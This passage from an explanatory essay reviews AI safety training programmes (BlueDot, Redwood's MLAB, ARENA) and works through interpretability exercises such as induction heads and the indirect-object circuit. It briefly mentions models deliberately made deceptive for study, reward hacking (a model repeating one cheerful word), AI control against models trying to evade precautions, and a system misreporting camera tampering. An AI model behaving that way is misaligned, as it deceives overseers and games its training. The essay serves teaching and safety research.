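Jones said he left out everything on his list because eight part-time weeks can't cover a fast-moving field with many research programmes. He described most of the course as "fairly empirical" and aimed at the kinds of AI systems that exist today. He didn't explain why he left out agent foundations in particular, and he gave two reasons to study it: future systems may not resemble present ones, and the field has no agreed definition of alignment.

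Lack of time is one reason BlueDot left out the mathematics, but probably not the only one. Jones's list also included research on interactions between AI systems and research on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive so they can study them. Both involve work on existing models, and the current course includes both in its core readings, even though it is shorter than the 2024 course. The reading on model organisms is in the interpretability unit, and the one on risks from many interacting systems is in Unit 1.

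*Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* (Jones, 2024) is the fullest account of how BlueDot revised its teaching. In the end-of-course survey, 6% of responses were requests for more technical content, and Jones added optional technical exercises to three sessions. Another 3% were complaints that the course was too intense or that its estimated reading times were too low, and he cut some core readings from the heaviest sessions.

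Some participants, especially in the less technical groups, found the interpretability readings hard, and the introductory article was among the four least popular items on the course. Many others enjoyed the interpretability and supervision sessions most, for the technical depth. BlueDot kept the topic but responded to the complaints by looking for easier introductions.

There is a good case for the cut. Someone who plans to test language models at a company would get little practical use from an hour on logical induction. Research that may take decades to produce useful results is also less urgent if developers soon build very capable systems that work like today's. The cut most affects the few participants with strong mathematics, who might have discovered this kind of research in the seventh week. They now have to learn about it from Jones's post or from someone else.

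An optional reading would not have helped many of them. Jones found that optional readings in the March 2024 round rarely had more than 20 readers, unless they had once been core readings or were mentioned in an exercise. He concluded that BlueDot should put most of its effort into the core list. Some people may have read optional items without marking them as read, but if a subject moves from the core list to the optional one, nearly everyone probably skips it.

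### The current course and the Project Sprint

The Technical AI Safety course is free and takes 30 hours, spread over six days or six weeks. For each unit, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others for a two-hour video meeting led by someone who knows the field. Applicants should already know roughly how developers train language models, and BlueDot offers a two-hour introduction for people who don't.

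The first unit covers why it is hard to build AI safely, with recent examples of models that found ways to earn a reward without doing the task. The second is on training, including attempts to remove dangerous knowledge from the data. In *Unit 3*, on evals, each participant picks Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta and studies how that company tests its models. BlueDot updates these readings often. Those who choose Anthropic read its safety policy and its reports on two 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

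The fourth unit covers interpretability. The fifth covers how to limit the harm from a model that may be dangerous. Its main technical subject is AI control, which means precautions that should work even if the model is trying to get around them. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 5* also includes readings on filters that block harmful requests and answers. In the last unit, participants choose an area to work on and write a one-page plan.

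The final project is now a separate course with its own application. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* describes 25 hours of work on a small project and a weekly one-hour meeting of about eight participants and an expert. BlueDot gives priority to people who have finished the technical course. Participants can apply for a grant for computing power, and they finish by publishing a blog post and a summary on social media. Earlier participants reproduced findings by METR, repeated existing evals, and fixed problems in TransformerLens, a software library for studying the insides of transformers.

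Applicants should be comfortable with programming, because the mentors help them choose and improve a project but don't teach them to code. People who can't program may write something instead, such as reflections on a BlueDot course or on how they could contribute to AI safety. BlueDot doesn't rule out mathematical projects, but it gives no examples of them. The 2022 list, by contrast, included the fixed point exercises as well as programming tasks.

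### What a reading course can teach and test

Reading and discussion suit questions whose answers a computer can't check. A programming exercise can show a learner how to find a circuit and confirm that they have found it, but it can't settle whether finding circuits will help anyone detect a deceptive model, which is the subject of the opposing essays in BlueDot's interpretability unit. The reading course also presents the approaches together, so participants can ask why someone would choose control over interpretability before working for months on either.

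The discussions may contain less argument than the readings. Jones reported that when groups voted on statements about AI, participants "agreed probably too much", and he tried more controversial statements. The readings may have persuaded them, or people who apply for such a course may already agree. He also found that groups had better discussions when the facilitator asked how to improve a proposal rather than only what was wrong with it.

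BlueDot's figures are good evidence that people liked the course and kept coming, but they don't measure what anyone learned. The average rating for a core reading in March 2024 was 4.35 out of 5, from more than 6,000 ratings. Jones found that 74% of participants attended the last session before the projects, up from an estimated 44% a year earlier. He compared this with completion rates of 2% to 15% for online courses of the same length. That comparison favors BlueDot, since people had to apply for its course and then had a small group expecting them each week.

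The projects come closer to a test, but many participants didn't finish one. In the March 2024 course, attendance fell from 74% at the last reading session to 54% at the first project session. BlueDot had moved people into new groups for the projects, which several facilitators called a mistake. 36% of participants submitted a project, up from 17% in the previous course. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reported that half of the June participants completed a project and that BlueDot rated 56% of the submissions as high-quality, compared with 42% in March. So roughly 28% of all participants produced work that BlueDot rated as high-quality in June, and about 15% in March. The rest may still have learned a great deal.

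Even a good project might be an essay, so completing the course doesn't show that someone can program. A participant may be able to explain why a network needs nonlinearities and still be unable to find the line of code that mixes up two dimensions of a tensor. The course couldn't test mathematical ability either, even when it covered agent foundations, because participants could discuss *Embedded Agents* without proving anything.

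BlueDot points participants to ARENA for programming practice. ARENA's transformer exercises are an optional resource in both the 2024 course and the current one, but they take days to complete, and participants have only a few hours for the interpretability unit.

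## MLAB: learning machine learning by writing it from scratch

MLAB gave participants programming practice that a reading group can't provide. *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (Buck and Nadeau, 2022) lists what the first group covered in January 2022. "Buck" is Buck Shlegeris, who posts under his first name, and Max Nadeau was his colleague at Redwood.

The list differs from the tentative plan published two months earlier in *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (Habryka and Buck, 2021). That plan gave one week to PyTorch, one to building transformers and one to training them, and it didn't mention interpretability or reinforcement learning. Interpretability ended up in all three weeks. Redwood had decided in late 2021 to make it one of two main research directions, according to *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (Shlegeris and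 Greenblatt, January 2026). That decision probably explains at least part of the change. Ryan Greenblatt wrote teaching material for MLAB before joining Redwood's research.

### Week one: from a renderer to a working network

Before the course, participants practised array programming, which means using one instruction to operate on a whole tensor instead of looping over its numbers. Their first task in Berkeley was to write a renderer, a program that draws a three-dimensional scene. One kind of renderer follows a ray from the camera through each pixel to find what the ray hits.

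In a two-dimensional example, the camera is at (0, 0) and one ray consists of the points (t, 0.5t), where t is positive. A wall runs from (4, 1) to (4, 3), so its points are (4, 1 + 2s), with s between 0 and 1. The ray meets the wall's line where t = 4 and 0.5t = 1 + 2s, which gives s = 0.5, so the ray hits the wall halfway along.

In three dimensions the walls become triangles, and each pair of ray and triangle gives three equations with three unknowns. Rendering 500 triangles at 100 by 100 pixels requires solving five million of these systems. A Python loop would be very slow, but PyTorch can solve them all with one command if the programmer puts them in a tensor of size 10,000 by 500 by 3 by 3. The exercise teaches people to keep track of tensor dimensions without involving a neural network, and many mistakes are visible in the picture.

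Participants then wrote ResNet, an image-recognition network from 2015 in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. They wrote every layer themselves, the most important kind being the convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across the image. With the weights −1 and 1, a convolution subtracts each pixel's brightness from the next one's, so a row with brightness 2, 2, 9, 9 becomes 0, 7, 0, where the 7 marks the edge between dark and light.

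Next they loaded weights from a trained ResNet into their own code. If every layer is right, the network recognises photographs without any training. If a participant has left out a step or swapped two dimensions, the weights may not fit, or the network may give wrong labels. People who have done this can turn a published description of a network into code and check that it works. Participants also tried some interpretability techniques on the finished network.

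### One step of backpropagation

The next exercises covered optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes in the weights. Suppose a network has a single weight w and predicts wx. If w = 2, x = 3 and the target is 5, the prediction is 6 and the squared error is 1. The gradient of (wx − 5)² with respect to w is 2(wx − 5)x, which is 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. A positive gradient means that raising w would raise the error, so the optimiser lowers w. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.01 × 6 = 1.94. The prediction becomes 5.82 and the squared error falls to 0.82² = 0.6724.

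The step size is a hyperparameter, a setting that the programmer chooses before training. A step size of 0.1 would give w = 1.4, a prediction of 4.2 and an error of 0.64, slightly lower than 0.6724, although the prediction is now too low. A step size of 0.2 would give w = 0.8, a prediction of 2.4 and an error of 6.76, and further steps would increase the error. For this one-weight network, we can calculate that training fails with any step size above 1/9. Nobody can do that calculation for a large network, so researchers try many values and compare the results. Participants ran such searches on remote computers. They also wrote optimisers, including stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples.

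Backpropagation finds the gradient by splitting the calculation into simple operations. Going forwards, the program computes the prediction p = wx = 6, the difference d = p − 5 = 1 and the loss L = d² = 1. It then works backwards:

- L changes 2d = 2 times as fast as d.
- d changes exactly as fast as p, so L also changes 2 times as fast as p.
- p changes x = 3 times as fast as w, so L changes 2 × 3 = 6 times as fast as w.

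The same pass gives a gradient for x, which is 2 × w = 4. The optimiser does not use it if x is fixed data. But in a deeper network, x is the output of the previous layer, and the program needs this 4 to calculate the gradients of that layer's weights.

Participants then wrote a simple clone of part of PyTorch that does all this automatically, even for calculations they had never seen. The program records every operation and its inputs, stores a derivative rule for each kind of operation, and goes through the record in reverse, applying these rules.

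It also has to handle values that affect the loss in more than one way. Programmers often add a penalty such as w² to the loss to keep weights small. In the example, w then contributes a gradient of 6 through the prediction and 2w = 4 through the penalty, so the correct total is 10. A program that overwrites the first number with the second returns 4. Training still runs without an error message, but the weights end up with the wrong values. Raising w to 2.001 and recalculating the loss can catch the mistake. The loss rises from 5 to about 5.01, an increase of about ten times the change in w.

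PyTorch adds gradients together for the same reason, and it keeps adding them from one training step to the next unless the programmer clears them. Beginners often forget to clear them, and someone who has written the addition themselves is more likely to recognise the mistake.

An optional day covered CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its graphics processors (GPUs), which most neural networks run on. Participants wrote kernels, small programs that a GPU runs on many numbers at once, and compared their speed with PyTorch's. The comparison is useful because one correct kernel can be much slower than another, often because it makes the chip wait for data from memory.

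### Weeks two and three: transformers, many GPUs and rewards

In the second week participants wrote two transformers, BERT and GPT-2. BERT, which Google released in 2018, fills in missing words using the text on both sides, while GPT-2 predicts what comes next using only the text so far. Participants loaded the real trained weights into their BERT, as they had with ResNet.

For GPT-2 they also wrote beam search, which generates text by keeping several candidate phrases at each step. Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 0.6 and "a" a probability of 0.4, and the most likely next word has a probability of 0.5 after "the" and 0.9 after "a". Choosing the most likely word each time produces a phrase with a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Beam search also keeps "a" as a candidate, so it finds a phrase with a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

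Participants then fine-tuned both models, that is, trained them further on new data. They trained BERT to sort texts into categories and GPT-2 to imitate a particular collection of texts. Fine-tuning lets a researcher give an existing model a new behaviour and study it, using a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train a model from scratch. The week also included interpretability exercises on GPT-2.

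The exercises on parallel training covered ways to use several GPUs at once. In data parallelism, each GPU has a copy of the model and handles some of the examples. If one GPU calculates a gradient of 6 for a weight and another calculates 2, both copies use the average, 4, so they stay identical. Data parallelism doesn't help if the model is too large for one GPU. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs, for example the first six layers of GPT-2 small on one and the last six on another. Tensor parallelism splits a single layer, so each GPU holds part of the same table of weights. Few newcomers needed these methods for GPT-2 small, but engineers at a company that trains large models need them.

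The third week introduced reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Participants wrote a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates how much reward will follow each possible action. Suppose an action earns 1 point now and leads to a situation where the best action has an estimated value of 5. If the programmer counts later rewards at 90% of their value, the target for the first action's estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the network had estimated 4, training moves the estimate towards 5.5. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the probabilities of actions directly, making actions that led to high rewards more likely.

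Participants also applied reinforcement learning to language models. Each choice of token is an action, and the program rewards the resulting text. Developers use the same basic approach to train chatbots on human ratings. It also lets participants produce a small alignment failure. For example, if the reward counts cheerful words, the model may learn to repeat one cheerful word over and over.

The third week also covered more interpretability and included an optional day on eliciting latent knowledge, a problem the Alignment Research Center had set out only weeks before. In the Center's example, an AI system guards a diamond. A thief might tamper with the camera so that the diamond still seems to be there, and the system might detect the tampering. If its trainers reward answers that look right to them, the system could learn to report what the camera shows instead of what it has detected.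 People who stayed for the optional fourth week did their own project and could question alignment researchers.

### Short exercises, two people and one screen

Buck and Nadeau told applicants to expect about eight hours of pair programming a day, plus lectures and readings. In pair programming, two people work on the same code, usually with one typing while the other checks and suggests. Over three weeks, participants did about 120 hours of pair programming, or 144 if they attended every optional sixth day. The organisers provided desktop computers with the software already installed, so participants didn't spend the first day installing it. They did not expect everyone to finish each day's material, and preferred participants to understand part of it well.

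Shlegeris thought MLAB differed from other curricula mainly in its small, carefully ordered exercises. Many people learn machine learning by reading papers or trying to reproduce a whole one. Someone attempting a reproduction might wait days for a result and then not know which of twenty steps was wrong. Students who write a single layer can check it within minutes, and he believed this faster feedback helped them learn much faster.

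He took the format from App Academy, the coding school he attended at 19. In the podcast he remembered classmates who badly needed a new career, including a wedding photographer from Minnesota. He also recalled that it was much easier to keep programming for hours when someone nearby could help with a problem. At MLAB, paid teaching assistants provided some of that help. Redwood required assistants who didn't already know the material to spend a month learning it first.

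The bootcamp was for strong programmers with about a year of university-level applied mathematics. Applicants needed to know basic vector calculus and what the eigenvectors of a matrix are (the directions that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning). They also had to be able to quickly learn the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output of a function changes with each input, and a notation that draws a tensor as a shape with one line for each dimension. These requirements are much closer to the mathematics in an engineering degree than to the logic and set theory on MIRI's reading list.

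Participants said they were surprised by how much they liked writing things themselves. Beth Barnes, who later led the evals organisation METR, called MLAB the best teaching she had experienced "by a fairly wide margin", though she added that she was socially close to Redwood. These comments don't show that people learned faster than they would have by reproducing papers, and Redwood published no comparison of the two methods.

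One weakness of the method is that the person who writes the exercises has already decided what is worth building and how to tell whether it works, and a researcher has to make both decisions. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* suggests that applicants to ARENA, the bootcamp that took over MLAB's format, learn the exercises beforehand and pass a test on them, then spend four weeks on short research projects. It recommends this partly because teaching assistants add less as language models get better at explaining. AI has also changed how much code a researcher needs to write. Shlegeris, for example, edited the podcast with custom software that he and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, wrote from scratch. Writing backpropagation by hand can still teach someone what a program ought to do, but it is less valuable as practice in producing code.

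### The case for leaving out alignment

In the survey at the end of the first run, participants mentioned being surprised by the lack of alignment content. Shlegeris defended this omission in the announcement of the second run, arguing that alignment research with machine-learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems. If this is true, competent machine-learning engineers should rarely fail at alignment research because they lack some other skill.

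Redwood's experience gives some reason to doubt it. In the podcast, Shlegeris regretted that Redwood had chosen interpretability research partly because it suited his talent for inventing mathematical concepts, instead of thinking harder about what a plan for safe AI would require. Greenblatt blamed poor judgement about which projects to prioritise and when to give up. Neither blamed a lack of engineering skill. Judgement about when to abandon a project is useful in any machine-learning research, so Greenblatt's explanation fits Shlegeris's original claim fairly well. Working out what a safety plan needs is more specific to alignment, and implementing BERT doesn't teach it.

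The claim also implies that MLAB prepared people for jobs unrelated to safety. Shlegeris accepted this, and thought the best curriculum for machine-learning work outside Redwood would be "not that different". Redwood relied on its choice of participants to direct the skills towards alignment, and strongly favoured applicants who wanted to work on alignment or another cause in effective altruism. It also held the bootcamp at Constellation, an office in Berkeley where participants could meet alignment researchers over lunch.

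Shlegeris further assumed that people could study the systems first and apply the knowledge to alignment later. The evidence against this would be graduates who never made the second step, or who made it badly because they didn't understand the problem. He said in the podcast that about 70% of the motivation for MLAB was to help people who were already interested in safety get jobs and do them better. Such people had less need of lectures on why alignment matters. He thought that many participants, perhaps most, now worked on safety, but that a lot of them would have done so anyway. (His memory of the details isn't exact. He recalled about 40 people in December 2021, whereas the announcement from May 2022 has 28 in January.)

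One participant, a young trader at a well-known firm, said at the time that he was very unlikely to give up his salary for safety work. He later took a safety job at an AI company. His case suggests that an engineering course can sometimes bring in an outsider, though it doesn't show what changed his mind. According to ML for Good's *ML4G 2.0*, the organisers of a bootcamp for beginners took inspiration from MLAB and ARENA but added many more workshops on strategy, governance and conceptual questions. The additions seem sensible for people who haven't yet read the arguments.

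Interpretability was Shlegeris's one exception to his rule of teaching general skills. He thought it was a good way to learn how the systems work and would help with many kinds of research. He would be wrong if other exercises taught the same things faster, or if interpretability exercises gave students a false idea of how models work. The second danger is real, because teachers naturally choose examples with clear answers. Later in 2022, *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues) included a warning from Shlegeris that Redwood had studied behaviours it expected to be easy to explain. He suspected that models mostly rely on huge numbers of small correlations.

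By 2026 Shlegeris thought Redwood should basically not have done interpretability research at all. His judgement was about how a laboratory should spend its time, so the exercises may still be good teaching. A student who looks inside GPT-2 learns how its parts fit together even if the explanation of its behaviour is incomplete.

His recommendation of MLAB to future theorists makes the most sense for those who study trained networks, because they need to know what training does and which assumptions are realistic. Someone working on Löb's theorem would gain less from three weeks of PyTorch, though the bootcamp might still help them judge whether their idea of an agent resembles anything developers build.

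### The second run and the end of MLAB

For the run that began in August 2022, Buck and Nadeau expected to teach transformer interpretability more systematically, because Redwood had researched it in the months since January. They also considered adding more mathematics and hoped to cover the material more efficiently.

A later two-week course in Oxford gives some idea of how the curriculum developed. Its organisers condensed Redwood Research's material into ten days, with three on transformer interpretability, including one on small models trained on algorithmic tasks, and two on reinforcement learning. The schedule kept the renderer, ResNet and the backpropagation exercise but had no sessions on BERT, parallel training, CUDA or eliciting latent knowledge. The organisers had to cut a week, so these omissions don't show that Redwood had dropped the topics.

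Redwood never ran a third MLAB. When someone asked in October 2022 whether REMIX was replacing it, Nadeau replied that there were no concrete plans "one way or the other". Redwood now says on its MLAB page only that it has no current plans for another run. In the podcast, Shlegeris called MLAB pretty successful and gave no reason for stopping.

The most likely explanation is that Redwood turned to other work. REMIX came only three months after MLAB's second run and reused its format of pair programming and prepared exercises for the first week. By the end of 2022, Shlegeris and Greenblatt had become much more pessimistic about interpretability, the part of the curriculum they had planned to expand, and in 2023 they were looking for new research directions. A bootcamp also takes up researchers' time, and MLAB had never been Redwood's main work.

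In October 2023, *Apply to the Constellation Visiting Researcher Program and Astra Fellowship* (AF, billz and colleagues, 2023) announced two new programmes at Constellation, which had helped to run both MLAB and REMIX. Constellation's *Visiting Fellows* page, from the same period, mentions possible tutorial support for fellows who wanted to work through MLAB's exercises before they arrived. In London, the organisers of ARENA had already built their own course partly from MLAB's material, as *ARENA 2.0* reports, and partly from a deep-learning curriculum by Jacob Hilton.

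## The transformer and interpretability exercises, step by step

ARENA kept MLAB's practice of having participants build things by hand, but its transformer week moves quickly from building models to investigating them. Participants write a small GPT, look for a known mechanism inside a trained one, reproduce a well-known paper and then try newer tools. The materials are public, so many more people can study them than ARENA can admit. BlueDot's online unit *Transformers and Mechanistic Interpretability* is made up of these exercises. It puts transformers and induction heads first and lists most of the rest as optional.

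The chapter took eight days in 2023, according to *ARENA 2.0*, but now has five, with several newer topics to cover. ARENA reported that some participants in June 2026 got through only about half of the intended material.

### Building a small GPT

GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The program replaces each token in the text with its number in the vocabulary, then uses that number to look up a row in a table called the embedding. In GPT-2 small, each row has 768 numbers. The program adds to this row a second one that depends on the token's position, so that later layers can use word order.

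These 768 numbers are the start of the token's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses this name for the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. If one of the numbers is 0.5, and the next two layers add 0.3 and −0.1, the layer after them receives 0.7. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask how much each part of the model contributed to it, and the rest of the week depends on this.

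Each attention head uses three tables of weights to turn a token's residual stream into a query, a key and a value, each with 64 numbers in GPT-2 small. To score an earlier token, the head multiplies the current token's query by the earlier token's key, number by number, and adds up the results. The whole calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is 64. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1.

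Suppose the current token can attend to two tokens, with raw scores of 16 and 0. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives scaled scores of 2 and 0. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are 7.39/8.39 = 0.88 and 1/8.39 = 0.12. If the two tokens' values start with 10 and −5, the head's result starts with 0.88 × 10 + 0.12 × (−5) = 8.2. A fourth table turns the 64 numbers in the result back into 768, and the head adds these to the current token's stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, while the values and the fourth table determine what it moves. Researchers can therefore study the two separately.

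A token must not attend to later tokens. The programmer prevents this with a mask, which replaces the scores of later tokens with a huge negative number, so their weights become zero. Without the mask, a model training on "the cat sat" could predict "sat" by copying it from the next position. The loss would fall, but the model would be useless for writing text, where there is no next word to copy.

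After the attention heads, each layer has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinearity and shrinks the result back to 768. After the last layer, another table turns the final stream into 50,257 scores called logits, one for each possible next token. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

Participants also train a transformer and sample text from one. A common sampling setting is the temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax. A higher temperature makes the text more varied. For example, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 at a temperature of 1, but 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 2.

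This exercise mainly trains people to handle tensors. For eight sentences of twenty tokens each, the queries of all twelve heads in a layer form a tensor of size 8 by 20 by 12 by 64, and the attention weights form one of size 8 by 12 by 20 by 20. The last two dimensions of the attention weights have the same size but different meanings, so applying softmax along the wrong one breaks the model without producing an error message.

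Someone can get all of this right by following the instructions and still not know what an attention head is for. An older set of exercises from Anthropic tests that understanding more directly by having the reader choose a head's weights by hand to carry out a given algorithm. Neither set of exercises requires the reader to think of a question about a trained model.

### Finding induction heads

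An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If a story mentions "Harriet Quill" and later "Harriet" again, the head makes "Quill" more likely to come next. Assume for simplicity that each name is one token. The mechanism has two steps:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head copies information from "Harriet" into the residual stream of "Quill". The stream of "Quill" now records that "Harriet" came before it.
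2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Harriet" has a query that matches tokens preceded by "Harriet". It puts most of its weight on "Quill", copies it, and so raises the logit of "Quill".

The same steps work for any two tokens A and B, including a pair that never appeared in training. The steps need two layers because the induction head uses the previous-token head's output. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in transformers with two layers of attention but not in those with one.

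Participants test for induction heads with a sequence of random tokens repeated once, such as "lamp seven river crown lamp seven river crown", because in ordinary text a model might predict a surname that it learned in training. A model that gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8 on each token, the natural logarithm of 50,257. A model with induction heads can do far better on the second copy. If it gives the right token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1.

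The drop in loss shows that something in the model is copying, and participants can use the attention weights to find where this happens. At the second "lamp", an induction head attends to "seven", three places back. The distance is one less than the length of the sequence for every token in the second copy, so the weights form a diagonal stripe when plotted. Participants can measure the average weight along this diagonal for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A previous-token head would have its stripe one place back, and a head that attends to earlier copies of the same token would have it four places back.

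The stripe is only half of the usual definition. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) also requires the head to make the copied token more likely. The test can also fail for reasons unrelated to induction. According to a tutorial for Penzai, another library for looking inside models, uniformly random tokens tend to confuse Google's Gemma model because they are so unlike its training text.

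To see the attention weights, participants use TransformerLens, a library by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, originally called EasyTransformer. It loads GPT-2 small with a single command and can return a cache of nearly every number the model calculated. Participants can also attach hooks, which are functions that run at a chosen point in the calculation and can change a value there. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda calls this intervening on an activation, where an activation is any of the model's internal values. For example, a participant can use a hook to set a head's output to zero, which researchers call ablation, and see whether the copying stops.

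The induction exercise is good practice in testing hypotheses, because the theory predicts exactly where the stripe should be. But participants already know what they are looking for and what it is called, so they don't experience having a dozen odd-looking attention patterns and no idea which ones matter.

Olsson and colleagues also made a much larger claim, that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to use earlier text to predict what follows. They studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 ablations. Induction heads formed early in training, during the same short period when the models became much better at predicting the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The researchers acknowledged that they had strong causal evidence for small models without MLPs, but mostly correlations for large ones.

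Later evidence supports the mechanism better than the larger claim. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers ablated every induction head in three models and tested them on artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse than before. Ablating the same number of other heads made little difference.

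But *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found that few-shot learning, where a model does a task after seeing a few examples of it in the prompt, depended mainly on "function vector" heads in the 12 models studied. The outputs of these heads encode which task the examples illustrate, and many of the heads had started out as induction heads earlier in training. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) confirmed the few-shot result in three more models. Ablating induction heads did more harm to the prediction of later tokens, which is close to what Olsson and colleagues had measured. Someone who finishes the exercise can be confident that induction heads exist and matter, but not that they explain how a model picks up a new task from examples.

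### Reproducing the study of Bob and Alice

ARENA used another replication as the sample of its material in a call for applicants. The exercise replicates *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), Redwood's study of how a language model completes sentences like "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI), after the grammatical role of the missing word, "Bob". It can be solved by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-2 small does something similar.

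They measured success by the logit difference, here the logit of "Bob" minus the logit of "Alice". Over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, it averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. In a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 means the right name is e^3.56, or about 35, times as likely as the wrong one. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because a sentence like this can also continue with "the" or "them". Nanda explains in the glossary that the logit difference isolates the choice between the two names from the question of why the model predicts a name at all. Results depend a good deal on the measure and the prompts. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the same model's accuracy on the task is about 80%.

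### A patching score

Activation patching identifies which of the model's internal values, or activations, the answer depends on. The participant needs two sentences that differ only in the relevant respect. The clean sentence could be the one above, in which Alice gives the apple and the right answer is "Bob". The corrupted sentence would have Bob give it instead, which makes the right answer "Alice". The participant runs the model on the clean sentence and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted sentence with one activation, such as a single head's output at the last word, replaced by the saved version. If the prediction moves back towards "Bob", the saved activation carried information about the answer.

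Suppose the logit difference, "Bob" minus "Alice", is 3 on the clean sentence, −1 on the corrupted sentence and 2 on the corrupted sentence with the patch. The patch raises the logit difference by 2 − (−1) = 3. The gap between the clean and corrupted sentences is 3 − (−1) = 4, so the patch restores 75% of it.

A participant can repeat this for every head and map the scores. The scores don't have to add up to 100%, because if one head passes its information to another, patching either might restore the same 75%. To separate direct effects from indirect ones, Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which replaces a head's output only along a chosen route, for example straight to the logits, and leaves what the other heads receive unchanged. They began at the logits and worked backwards, looking at each stage for earlier heads that influenced the ones they had just found.

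### The heads that Redwood found

The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The table shows what they do in the sentence about the apple.

| Class | Where it attends | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | From "went" to the first "Alice" | Record which word came before "went" |
| Duplicate-token heads | From the second "Alice" to the first | Signal that the name has appeared before, and where |
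| Induction heads | From the second "Alice" to "went" | Send the same signal by the induction mechanism |
| S-inhibition heads | From the last word to the second "Alice" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "Alice" |
| Name movers | From the last word to "Bob" | Copy "Bob" to the output |
| Negative name movers | From the last word to the names | Make the name they attend to less likely |
| Backup name movers | Varies from head to head | Take over the copying if the name movers are gone |

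The evidence is strongest for the name movers, which put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. The researchers also calculated what each name mover would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five most likely outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues expected the model to fail when they removed all the name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight backup heads took over. Newcomers can learn from this that an ablation with little effect doesn't prove that the ablated part did nothing. Researchers are still working out what such recoveries mean. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), whose subtitle refers to the "semblance" of self-repair, tests its explanation on two of the same name movers.

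Another lesson is what to put in place of the part removed. Setting a head's output to zero gave erratic results, so Wang and colleagues replaced it with the head's average output over many sentences. If all those sentences repeat a name, the average still contains the information that some name is repeated, which the ablation should remove. They therefore took the averages from sentences with three different names.

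### How good the explanation was

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit by replacing every other head's output with its average. The logit difference was then within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so they credited the circuit with 87% of the performance. They also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to see whether performance dropped equally. It did for randomly chosen sets of heads, but when they searched for the worst case, they found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the full model's logit difference. They acknowledged that the circuit had failed this test. They also left the MLPs unexplained, although the model couldn't do the task without them.

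The circuit led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned the right name again, such as "Bob had a good day", and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Mentioning the wrong name again instead had no such effect. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

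Four years later, the circuit looks like a good account of GPT-2 small's correct answers on these sentences but a poor account of its errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared the circuit's choices with the model's on each sentence. The circuit reproduced 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 15.2% of its errors, so it picked the right name in most of the cases the model got wrong. On a fresh set of 26,000 sentences, Zhang and colleagues raised the share of errors reproduced from 14% to 75% by restoring attention heads at 63 more combinations of head and position, with almost no loss on the correct answers. The original tests gave these missing parts little weight because they had hardly affected the average score.

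This is a serious problem for safety work, since safety researchers usually want to explain the failures. The circuit is also specific to one model. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained a transformer with one layer and two heads to do a symbolic version of the task, so the task itself requires far fewer than 26 heads.

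The replication teaches participants to read a paper by reproducing it. They learn to ask what each plot measures, which sentences supplied the averages and what result would have counted against the claim. They don't learn how to find a task worth studying, because Redwood had already chosen one. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* covers much of the same analysis for people who want a guided version. ARENA suggests that a capstone could apply the method to another circuit or improve path patching. Participants would then have no published answer to compare with theirs.

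### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Attention heads are convenient to study because GPT-2 small has only 144 of them. The numbers inside a layer are harder to interpret, partly because of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as being Python code or a Bible verse.

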